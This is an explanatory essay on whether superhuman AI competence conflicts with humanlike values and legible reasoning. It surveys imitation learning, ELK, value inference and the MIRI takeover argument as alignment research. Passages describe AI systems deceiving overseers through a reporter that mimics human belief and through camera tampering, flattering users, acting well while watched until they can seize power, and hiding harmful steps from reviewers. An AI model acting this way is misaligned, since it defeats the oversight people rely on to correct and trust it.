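# Superhuman competence versus humanlike values and legible reasoning in AI

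## What superhuman competence, humanlike values and legibility mean

Superhuman competence in artificial intelligence (AI) means performing a task better than the best people can. Chess programs have had it for decades, and developers want it in science and medicine too. They also want AI systems to have humanlike values and to be legible, meaning that a person can follow their reasoning and output. Researchers disagree about whether one system can have all of this. The strongest performance often comes from non-human strategies, which skilled people do not use and would not predict. One example is the 37th move AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yet most tools for checking an AI system, or for teaching it what people want, rely on the assumption that its mind is somewhat like a human one.

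### How AI systems learn

Much of the disagreement turns on where a system's skill comes from, and a kitchen is enough to show the main methods.

An apprentice who watches a baker and copies each movement is doing imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. In the simplest case, the learner gets a list of situations, each paired with what the expert did, and training adjusts the learner until it would do the same.

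In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error instead of copying an expert. It receives a score for each attempt and does more of whatever earned high scores, without being told what method to use. RL can need millions of trials before it performs acceptably, according to *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model processes a huge amount of mostly human text and learns to predict what comes next, so that after "cream the butter and" it gives "sugar" a high probability. This is close to imitation learning, with millions of writers as the expert. RL usually follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers reward answers that people prefer and, in mathematics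 and coding, answers that pass an objective check. Today's language models therefore combine both methods, first learning human habits from text and then having those habits shifted by later training towards whatever scores well.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once gives "sugar cube". A model that reasons in writing considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then settles on the correct answer, a coffee bean. The writing improves the answer and gives an overseer something to read. The reasoning isn't always tidy. In this example, the model writes that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", then says in the next sentence that the coffee bean fits better. A chain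 of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI system instead of the text it writes. Nearly all of these systems contain a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strength of the connections. Researchers record the activity of those units and try to work out what it represents.

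### Why imitation stays near human level

Imitation learning is not generally meant to outperform the expert it copies, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, though they list some methods that add extra mechanisms to improve on a flawed expert. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same point and adds that when imitators do beat people, they typically do so by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably.

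Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the intuition into a proof. Suppose that $k$ experts contribute equally to the training data, and that expert $i$ chooses action $y$ in situation $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A perfect imitator with unlimited data ends up with the average of their habits:

$$\hat{f}(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Expected reward $R$ is linear in these probabilities, so the imitator's reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

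$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member. The plain imitator never beats the best expert.

A model trained to imitate people can still outperform them if developers lower its "temperature", which shifts probability towards the likeliest option until the model nearly always picks it. Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the best move 60% of the time. A plain imitator also finds it 60% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues show that low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the players the model imitates. They then trained models on Lichess games between people rated below a set ceiling. At very low temperature, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass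 its data, which the researchers connect to a lack of diversity in the games.

A rating of 1500 is far below master level. Voting helps because it cancels the mistakes that people don't share, but it can't correct the ones most of them make. If 60% of players fall for the same trap in a position, the majority vote picks the mistake every time. Voting also can't select a move that nobody plays.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this cancelling of errors skill denoising and describes two other ways a language model can exceed its sources. Skill selection is drawing on whichever source is good at the question at hand, and skill generalization is extending what the sources know to questions none of them could answer. So a model that only imitated people can still outdo any one person, most obviously in breadth. Superhuman competence requires outdoing the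 best specialist at her own specialty, which is harder. A developer could also ask a model to predict people who have never existed, such as scientists of a later century. Even then, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the model could not go beyond what some conceivable human could do.

Rewarding results sets no such limit. The tasters' scores rise as the cake improves, whether or not any baker would have tried the recipe. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the RL researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) add that a learner cannot discover anything the expert fails to appreciate if the expert marks the recipe just by reading it, but can if somebody eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. They call the expert's marking an "impenetrable ceiling". That is probably too strong, since people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, but expert marking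 does seem to limit the learner more than tasting does.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a 2024 Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more through RL, and proved theorems "in a manner quite different to human mathematicians". Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret. Their concession deserves some weight because neither is sceptical of the method. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026), people have often considered Silver one of its most dogmatic proponents.

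### Four senses of "humanlike"

A system can resemble people in its behaviour, concepts, motives or inner workings. Arguments about AI often shift from one of these to another, although a system can quite easily resemble people in one way and not in the others.

Behaviour is what a system does, and two systems can behave alike but work differently. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both answer 56 to seven times eight, but only the child learned the times tables. Image classifiers (programs that identify what is in a picture) label most photographs as people would, yet someone who knows how can alter an image so that the classifier gets it badly wrong while a person would not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses image classifiers in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* to show that a system can classify in a somewhat non-human way and still be reliable enough for real use.

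Concepts are the categories a system uses to sort the world, and motives are what it tries to bring about. Pretraining on human text plausibly gives a language model many human concepts, including "honesty" and "helpfulness", very early in its development. A con artist understands honesty without valuing it. Carlsmith accepts that an AI system could likewise understand these concepts without caring about them, though he thinks that having them early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

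A system with humanlike motives can also behave in ways a human would not. A medical AI might have the same goal as a good doctor, the patient's recovery, and prescribe a treatment that no doctor would have thought of. People who ask for both superhuman competence and humanlike values are hoping for roughly this.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a training method that aims at this. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it, it tries to infer why an expert acts as she does, whereas ordinary imitation learning learns how she acts. The learner watches the baker, infers her goal, and then uses RL to pursue it, perhaps better than she does. This is one form of value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or words. This is difficult because people make mistakes. If the baker burns a loaf because the phone rang, the learner must not conclude that she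 likes burnt bread, so it needs some model of how people make mistakes.

Inner workings are the processes that lead from input to output, and how much they matter is disputed. Carlsmith warns against reading too much into differences at this level, because human behaviour also emerges from a messy mix of rules of thumb. He prefers to compare the behaviour of whole systems. But two systems can agree on every tested case and still differ on a new one. Carlsmith grants that alien motives are harder for people to predict in new situations.

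### Legible, humanlike and good

A humanlike system could still be hard to follow, since even human experts cannot always explain their judgments. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to explain how she knows. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raises the possibility that many demanding tasks rest on intuition and planning that human actions reveal poorly, which would make such skill hard to copy as well as hard to explain. Reasoning can also be legible without being humanlike. Every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a patient person or a simple program can check it, although no mathematician thinks that way.

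A system that resembles people is not necessarily good, or even correct. People can be cruel, and a system that learned from them could be cruel in the same ways. It could also inherit their errors. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago and so explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", since many people sometimes fall well short of high moral standards. An AI system with average human values would not meet that standard. But the higher standard brings back the original problem in another form, because people would have to recognise moral judgement better than their own.

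Legibility doesn't guarantee goodness either. A clearly written plan for a fraud is legible, but anyone who reads it has a chance to catch the fraud in time.

### The tension in three claims

The case that superhuman competence conflicts with humanlike values and legible reasoning comes down to this:

1. The best performance uses non-human strategies.
2. Oversight and value learning depend on the system's resemblance to people.
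3. Therefore each gain in competence costs something in humanlike values or legibility, and each gain in those costs competence.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if the resemblance a system loses by adopting non-human strategies is the same one that oversight and value learning rely on. The four senses of "humanlike" give some reason to doubt that. A strange strategy is a difference in behaviour, and perhaps in inner workings, but value learning may need only shared concepts and a decent model of human error, and some kinds of oversight may need only an output that people can check. Similarly, a baker who invents a new recipe can still write it down and want her guests to enjoy the cake.

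The words "each gain" also make the claim very strong. A system that is bad at baking can improve a great deal before it has to do anything a human baker would find odd, so a real conflict might arise only near or above the level of the best people, and perhaps only in some fields.

There are four views on how much of this argument to accept. The most pessimistic is that the conflict is unavoidable, because whatever makes a mind far more capable than people also stops them from understanding it well enough to steer it. A more practical view is that developers should keep AI close to human thought, by training it on human examples or penalising departures from them, and accept some loss of performance if necessary. Carlsmith argues that strange minds could still behave safely if they follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power in the situations they actually meet. The most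 hopeful view is that capable minds come to share many concepts with people, because both have to make sense of the same world.

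## The view that the conflict is built in

Pessimists think the conflict comes from the nature of very capable minds, so better engineering might reduce but could not remove it. The broadest argument for this starts from how people understand other minds.

### A dilemma about how AI works inside

In 2023 the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen posed a dilemma about AI that can do almost every task, including very long ones, at least as well as a person competent at it. If such a system works internally much as people do, its abilities can grow very fast; otherwise, people will struggle to align it, meaning to get it to try to do what they would want on reflection.

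To count as humanlike in this sense, a system must share most of the sources of human ability, but it doesn't have to get angry or be slow at arithmetic. Nobody can yet describe most of these sources. For example, a mathematician can often tell that an approach is promising long before she can justify it, and whatever mental process lets her do this would be one of them.

If an AI system shared features of the human mind's design, developers could improve on that design in ways that biology doesn't allow. Benson-Tilsen imagines a mind that can draw on every relevant thought in the world as it thinks, and imagines copying the most productive habits of great scientists into ten thousand minds. Ideas are often useful in combination, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, while 1,000 ideas make 499,500. Even if few pairs are any good, ten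 times as many ideas could give about a hundred times as many good pairs. Such a mind could also learn from projects that last longer than a human life.

This half of the dilemma supports the pessimist's view less than it seems to. A mind that grows quickly leaves people little time to notice mistakes, but nothing in the argument shows that it loses human concepts or motives as it grows. The system described in the argument is even superhuman because it is humanlike inside. The pessimist needs a further claim, perhaps that a person with ten thousand copies of herself would not keep her old values for long. That might be true, but it needs its own evidence.

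The other, more troubling half is that we can't understand an alien mind the way we understand each other. People do this largely by assuming a shared context. If a colleague picks up her coffee cup and heads for the kitchen, you don't need a theory of her brain to guess what she wants. A cup means much the same to both of you, so you can guess by thinking about what you would want. But a researcher might find something inside an alien system that looks like the idea of a cup and still not know what the system would do because of it, since the effect of an idea depends on the rest of the mind.

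Benson-Tilsen thinks that watching a system to learn its habits yields only shallow rules, which hold until the system starts to apply its abilities to a new kind of situation. If a colleague of ten years won the lottery, you could make a decent guess at what she would do, even if you had never seen her rich, because you can imagine being rich yourself. With an alien colleague, you would have only the ten years of office behaviour to go on. Errors in your picture of it that never mattered before could now matter a great deal, and it might resolve conflicts among its own drives in a way that nobody outside could foresee. Benson-Tilsen expects any powerful mind to go through many changes of this kind. He also doesn't expect researchers to explain the alien parts of such a mind in time, given how hard they find it to explain the sources of their own abilities.

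He allows exceptions. Watching behaviour can be enough if the system never meets a new kind of situation, and people can follow it into new situations if they share the ability it is using. Some constraints, such as those of proof, law and negotiation, may also apply to very different minds, but he can't see how to specify them for a mind that keeps growing unless people understand what drives its behaviour. He adds that a system might be hard to understand and still be safe and useful, and that all his reasoning might be wrong.

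The exceptions include a large part of mathematics and some software, because a formal proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. The dilemma is also strongest for systems at either extreme, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that a system could be an ambiguous mix. Today's language models are probably such a mix, since they learned many human concepts from text but are built very differently from people. When people guess about these models by analogy with themselves, some guesses will be right and others wrong, and it is hard to know in advance which. The argument therefore gives good reason to worry about assigning such a system an open-ended job in new circumstances, but much less reason to worry about a job whose result people can check.

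### Telling wants from mistakes

To learn what people want, an AI system must decide which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to decide this.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy $\pi$ is what she would do in every situation. The reward function $R$ is how much she values each action in each situation. The planner $p$ is the process that turns her wants into actions, with all its biases and blunders. The three fit together like this:

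$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour $\pi$ cannot determine its reward function $R$, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out the first, because the second can always make up the difference.

Suppose Anna is playing chess against her nephew. She could take his queen and win, but she pushes a pawn and loses. At least three explanations fit:

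| What Anna wants | How she turns wants into moves | What she plays |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Badly: she picks the move that serves her goal worst | The losing pawn move |
| To lose | Well: she picks the move that serves her goal best | The losing pawn move |
| Nothing in particular | She pushes that pawn whatever she wants | The losing pawn move |

The first two rows are mirror images. Let $-R$ be the reward function with every value reversed, so that losing is worth what winning was worth before. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel:

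$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Watching more games would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the observer still cannot choose between the explanations. A groan from Anna when she loses would not help either, because it is one more action to explain, and she might be groaning to hide her delight from her nephew.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not let the observer rule out a secret wish to lose, however far-fetched it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann used a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few characters to the program, so "wants to lose and plays well" is about as simple as "wants to win and plays badly". Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that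 Anna wanted to make exactly the moves she made and carried out her wishes perfectly, which takes hardly more information to describe than the moves themselves. A realistic explanation probably takes more, because it has to specify her biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture supported by examples.

A wrong guess could be harmful. A system that wrongly concluded that Anna likes losing would help her lose, and the better it was at chess, the more reliably it would do so.

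Yet her nephew can tell what happened. People routinely make such judgments, and often agree about them, because they share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They see "no reason for despair", since a few such assumptions and enough data might be sufficient. One such assumption might be that people who sit down to a game usually want to win it. An AI system would need these assumptions, but it would not need to play chess the way people do or otherwise think like a person. Pretraining may well supply many of the assumptions, since human writing is full of people who try to do something and fail.

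So the result rules out learning values from bare behaviour plus a general preference for simplicity, but it does not show that a superhuman system can't learn them. The remaining difficulty is that people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. These differences hardly matter in chess, but they matter more when a patient refuses a treatment that would probably help her and the system has to decide whether she is making a mistake or wants something that most patients don't.

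### Getting a system to report what it knows

Even if a system had learned what people want, people would still need a way to find out what it was doing. The obvious way is to ask it, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might give answers that are clear but false.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and then tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video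 without taking the tampering into account, so in that sense the system "knows" that the diamond is gone.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can grade its answers only when they know the truth themselves, so they train it on easy cases and hope it will also be honest in hard ones.

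Two different reporters would score perfectly in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms and answers from that. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If the thief carries the diamond out in full view of the camera, both report that it is gone. If he tampers with the camera well enough, the direct translator still reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training could not include such a case, because nobody could have labelled it correctly. If the people labelling the easy cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies their mistakes.

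Christiano and colleagues tried several repairs. In one, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then supply the true answers. That would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise. The system might later use a trick that depends on facts about transistors that no human knows. Other AI systems could help people learn such facts, but this might take far more resources than training the predictor did. A system that predicts how a protein folds may take far fewer resources to build than one that can also explain why it folds that way. In the worst case, the best model of the world has no component that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", and people would not know where in it to look.

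In this argument, the problem depends on how competent the system is. While the system is weak, people can see what it has done, so a human simulator does no harm. The two reporters give different answers only when the system can do things that people can't detect.

Christiano and colleagues, though, were looking for a method that would succeed in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure, however unlikely. They didn't argue that training would usually produce a human simulator. They thought direct translation might be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and they saw no insurmountable obstacle to a solution. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions, describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A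 human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This test seems useful, but a reporter could pass it with answers that depend on what really happened and still aren't true.

The question about the diamond may also be one of the easier ones to translate. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* separates everyday concepts, such as dogs and tables, from the theoretical ones that people use to explain the basic structure of the world. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' theoretical concepts, while the concept of a dog has barely changed. A very capable system might likewise invent new physics but keep something close to the everyday concepts, although it is disputed whether capable minds tend to share concepts with people. If it did keep them, some legibility would be lost, but people could still get a true answer to "Is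 the diamond in the vault?" long after they could no longer follow the answer to "How did you protect it?"

### The argument from strange drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further than any of this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the motives of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, would be so strange that it would destroy everything people value. Carlsmith sets out the argument roughly as follows:

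1. AI systems built with anything like current methods will have a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What a system with such drives wants most is a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system with such drives could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if people build superintelligence with these methods, the result will be a world that is almost worthless by human standards.

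The support for the first premise comes mainly from evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss squirrels, which hoard nuts without understanding winter. Planning for winter would take a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive before one could evolve, so they evolved an instinct to hoard instead. Similarly, a liking for sugar and fat led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Soares said of AI on the Clearer Thinking podcast, "You don't get what you train for." He and Yudkowsky think that training also picks up whatever mechanism improves behaviour soonest, and that the mechanism can stop serving its original purpose once the system has more intelligence and more options.

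Their example from current AI is flattery. Developers rewarded answers that people liked, and some models learned to flatter users, even users who were losing touch with reality. The training data did not distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they had been helped. Similarly, the two reporters that Christiano and colleagues describe fit their training data equally well.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that pretraining on human text doesn't keep a model's mind close to ours. Suppose someone picks the primes 53 and 61, multiplies them, and writes "3233, 53, 61". The writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factor 3233 to predict the rest. Similarly, an actress who can predict and play your mistakes need not be prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models solved this different and harder problem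 by thinking as people do. Commenters on the essay reasonably objected that the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how a system performs it. Reasoning somewhat as a person does may be a good way to predict what she will write next. The essay therefore shows that a model can come to work very differently from the people it predicts, but not that it will.

The comparison to evolution also has a problem. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But language models plausibly acquire human concepts early. Quintin Pope adds, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream because there was no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. Penalties help with any behaviour that appears in training,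 but they help less with options that only a much more capable system would have, which are the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

How strange would the drives be? Yudkowsky has argued that an alien who knew how evolution shaped human taste would expect people to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream. Someone has since made the dish and written a post about it titled *And it was surprisingly good*. The alien would have failed to predict ice cream, but would have correctly predicted that people like fat and sugar. This is not a rigorous test, but it suggests that knowing how a mind was shaped can tell an outsider roughly what it will like, even if the details are surprising.

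Carlsmith points out that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of heuristics, which shows that a messy origin isn't enough to make a mind alien. Yudkowsky and Soares already agree that people are like this, and use them as their main example of minds that ended up wanting something other than what the process that shaped them selected for. But they still need a reason to think that an AI system's heuristics will differ from ours in ways that matter. Yudkowsky offers one in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander. He argues that some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather only because they already have the machinery to respond to cold. Raising a child likewise triggers complicated machinery that the child was born with. An AI system lacks that machinery, so similar treatment need not produce similar values. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't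 tell us how much of the machinery's effect a model could pick up from the writings of people who had it.

Evidence from current systems is mixed. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which chatbots fed users' delusions, and argue that their theory predicts them. These cases suggest that training can miss its target, but they are weaker evidence that the result is alien, because flattering someone to win approval is a very human vice. Carlsmith observes that when current models misbehave badly, they mostly do so for reasons that people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He adds that anyone who counts the bad cases as evidence should count the good ones too. Even so, he finds some models' written reasoning creepy, and thinks it plausible that their motives are quite strange underneath.

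The second premise depends less on AI motives being strange than it first appears to. MIRI's *The Problem* compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win, not out of hatred. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody in the way, so a system that pursued the wrong goal hard enough would push people aside. This applies to any goal that is slightly wrong, including one that closely resembles a human goal. Carlsmith accepts that extreme pursuit of almost any imperfect long-term goal would end badly. If so, making a system's motives more humanlike would not be enough to make it safe, and the danger comes from the extreme pursuit at least as much as from the strange motives. Carlsmith would therefore build systems that follow instructions and have no long-term goals of their own. MIRI doubts that developers can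 neatly separate following instructions from having such goals, because succeeding at long and difficult tasks requires a system to keep pursuing an objective past every obstacle.

The third premise, about power, is the furthest from present evidence. A review in Lawfare lists among the questions the book leaves open whether a misaligned system would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The second question matters because if strange drives show up in weaker systems, developers may be able to find and correct them in time. MIRI replies that a capable system could behave well until it had a real chance to take over, just as watching a candidate play a board game, when he knows he is being watched, doesn't show whether he would abuse power. This is a strong objection to relying on behaviour alone but a weaker one to examining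 a system's internals, though MIRI thinks the methods for doing that are nowhere near good enough yet.

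## The view that AI should be kept close to human thought

One answer to the pessimists is that developers should avoid building alien minds. On this view, they should start from human behaviour or reasoning and add ability without straying far from it, even if the resulting systems are somewhat weaker than they could be. People could then understand these systems using the same assumptions that help them understand each other.

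Some sceptics find part of this convincing. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, mostly accepts that a system trained almost entirely to imitate human text would plan only in typically human ways, which don't include overthrowing humanity. But he doubts that anyone could build AI powerful enough to transform the world by this method. Supporters of the view therefore need ways to make AI more capable than humans while keeping its behaviour humanlike.

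### Averaging out mistakes

Majority voting made some of the chess models trained on Lichess games stronger than the players they copied. Abreu and colleagues tested how far this effect can go, using a large set of facts about invented people and places. Each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on their writing still got more than 80% of the facts right. Because the false beliefs varied, the 20 or so experts who knew a fact usually outnumbered those who shared any one mistake about it.

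The benefit of imitation seems to shrink as the people being imitated get better. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate players of particular strengths. The weakest versions seem to outplay the people they copy. The strongest version copies players rated 1900 to 1999 and seems to play worse than they do, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, programs that only imitate had not risen above the middle of the expert range, even when they learned from masters' games. This is probably because strong players look many moves ahead, and a program that copies their final choices doesn't learn to do the same.

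Averaging can do more if developers apply it to very small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of any other. Suppose that the model gives the right move with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The vote then picks the right move with probability

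$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A model that gets 99% of moves right would typically make its first mistake after about a hundred moves. If an answer must be four votes ahead to be accepted, the system makes a mistake about once in 96 million moves, which gives it a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without one. Meyerson and colleagues finished it without a mistake, using fairly small models.

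However, they decided in advance what counted as a step, and the best strategy for this puzzle is well known. Voting can make a system far more reliable than any person at following a known procedure, which would be valuable in a hospital pharmacy, for example, but it doesn't find a better procedure.

### Combining many human-sized steps

Some tasks are too hard for people to do or even to judge, so developers can't train an AI on them with human demonstrations or scores. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for such tasks. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of an AI assistant and combines their answers. This team should do a little better than the assistant could alone. Developers then train the assistant to give the team's answers directly, a step known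 as distillation, and the person uses copies of the improved assistant for harder questions.

One of their test problems is like a game of pass the parcel. Imagine 64 players, each of whom always passes the parcel to the same person, and no two of whom pass it to the same one. If Anna starts, who has the parcel after 40 passes? The person in charge can look up single passes, and she knows that 40 passes are just 20 passes followed by another 20. Training goes roughly like this:

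1. At first the assistant answers at random, but the person can work out two or three passes by looking up each one. The assistant learns to copy those answers.
2. The person can now answer questions about four to seven passes. For seven, she asks the assistant about three passes, then about three more from wherever the parcel has got to, and looks up the last one herself. The assistant learns these answers too.
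3. Each further round roughly doubles the range, to 15 passes, then 31, then 63.

By the end, the person can ask who has the parcel 20 passes after Anna and hear "Ben", then ask who has it 20 passes after Ben and hear "Clara". The person never does anything harder than splitting a number in two and looking up a pass. Once trained on such answers, the assistant goes straight from the original question to "Clara".

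On this problem and four others, the assistant learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed about 7,000 demonstrations of how to split up the parcel question, whereas learning these tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a simple program took the place of the person in every experiment, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems.

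Christiano and colleagues think people can often handle a task too hard for them by splitting it into smaller questions for copies of an AI assistant. To compare two designs for a city's transport system, a person could ask separate copies about costs, likely delays and which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. She would then have to decide how much weight to give each answer, which is partly a question of values. The assistant would learn her values from these decisions while learning the task. This is the method's main attraction for anyone who wants both superhuman competence and humanlike values.

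Some problems may not split into smaller questions this way. Sometimes a scientist makes progress because she sees the whole problem differently, and no list of smaller questions would have led her there. Christiano and colleagues reply that the team doesn't have to be efficient, since the assistant can learn from it even if it does only 10% better than a single copy. That requirement is modest, but the team has to meet it in every round, even when the assistant already knows more than the person coordinating the team.

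Distillation also makes the assistant's reasoning less legible. Christiano and colleagues say that the trained assistant will generally not follow the steps that the team used. Its answers come from human judgement, but its inner workings may not resemble human reasoning at all.

Developers could keep all the steps instead, but that would be slow, and the record might be too long for anyone to use. Any single move in the Towers of Hanoi experiment is easy to check, but nobody would want to check a million. If one step in a million were harmful, a reviewer who read a thousand at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Another AI system could read them all, but people would then have to trust that system. Some harmful plans also consist of steps that each look harmless, so checking every step might not reveal them.

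### Improving on human behaviour with an anchor

Developers can also let a system search for better actions but penalise it for departing from an anchor policy, which is a model of human behaviour. Jacob and colleagues build the penalty into what the system tries to maximise. For a single decision, let $t(a)$ be the probability that a person would choose action $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the value the system expects from it. The system chooses its own probabilities $p(a)$ to maximise

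$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, t)$$

The first term is the expected value of the system's choice. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,t)$ is the KL divergence of $p$ from $t$. If an observer sees the system's choices and is trying to work out whether a person made them, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence each choice gives him that the system made it. It is zero if the system chooses exactly as people do, and high if it often does things that people almost never do. $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the total.

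At the best $p$, the system can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This means that $Q(a) - \lambda \log\frac{p(a)}{t(a)}$ must be the same for every action, which gives

$$p(a) \propto t(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The system starts from the human probabilities and raises those of the more valuable actions. Suppose that a player has three possible moves, worth 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80, and that people hardly ever find the best one:

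| | Move worth 0.50 | Move worth 0.55 | Move worth 0.80 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.52 |
| System, $\lambda = 1$ | 58.6% | 40.1% | 1.3% | 0.52 |
| System, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 41.6% | 44.5% | 13.9% | 0.56 |
| System, $\lambda = 0.02$ | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.80 |

The system is barely better than the people it copies when the penalty for departing from the anchor is high, but when the penalty is low, it nearly always plays a move that only one person in a hundred would choose. It can never play a move that has zero probability under the anchor, however low the penalty is.

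The penalty doesn't distinguish brilliant moves from mistaken ones. If the system has overestimated the third move, which is really worth 0.10, a low $\lambda$ leads the system to play a bad move and a high one prevents it. Developers who don't fully trust the estimated values have to give up some real discoveries to guard against false ones. A moderate $\lambda$ can still be useful, since Jacob and colleagues found that programs moderately anchored to human play in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy were stronger than pure imitators and predicted human moves at least as well.

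By 2024, developers of leading language models were using a similar penalty to keep a model close to one trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that the predictive model only approximates people. Its predictions are uncertain in new situations, so it gives some probability to things that no person would do. RL can then train the system to do those things.

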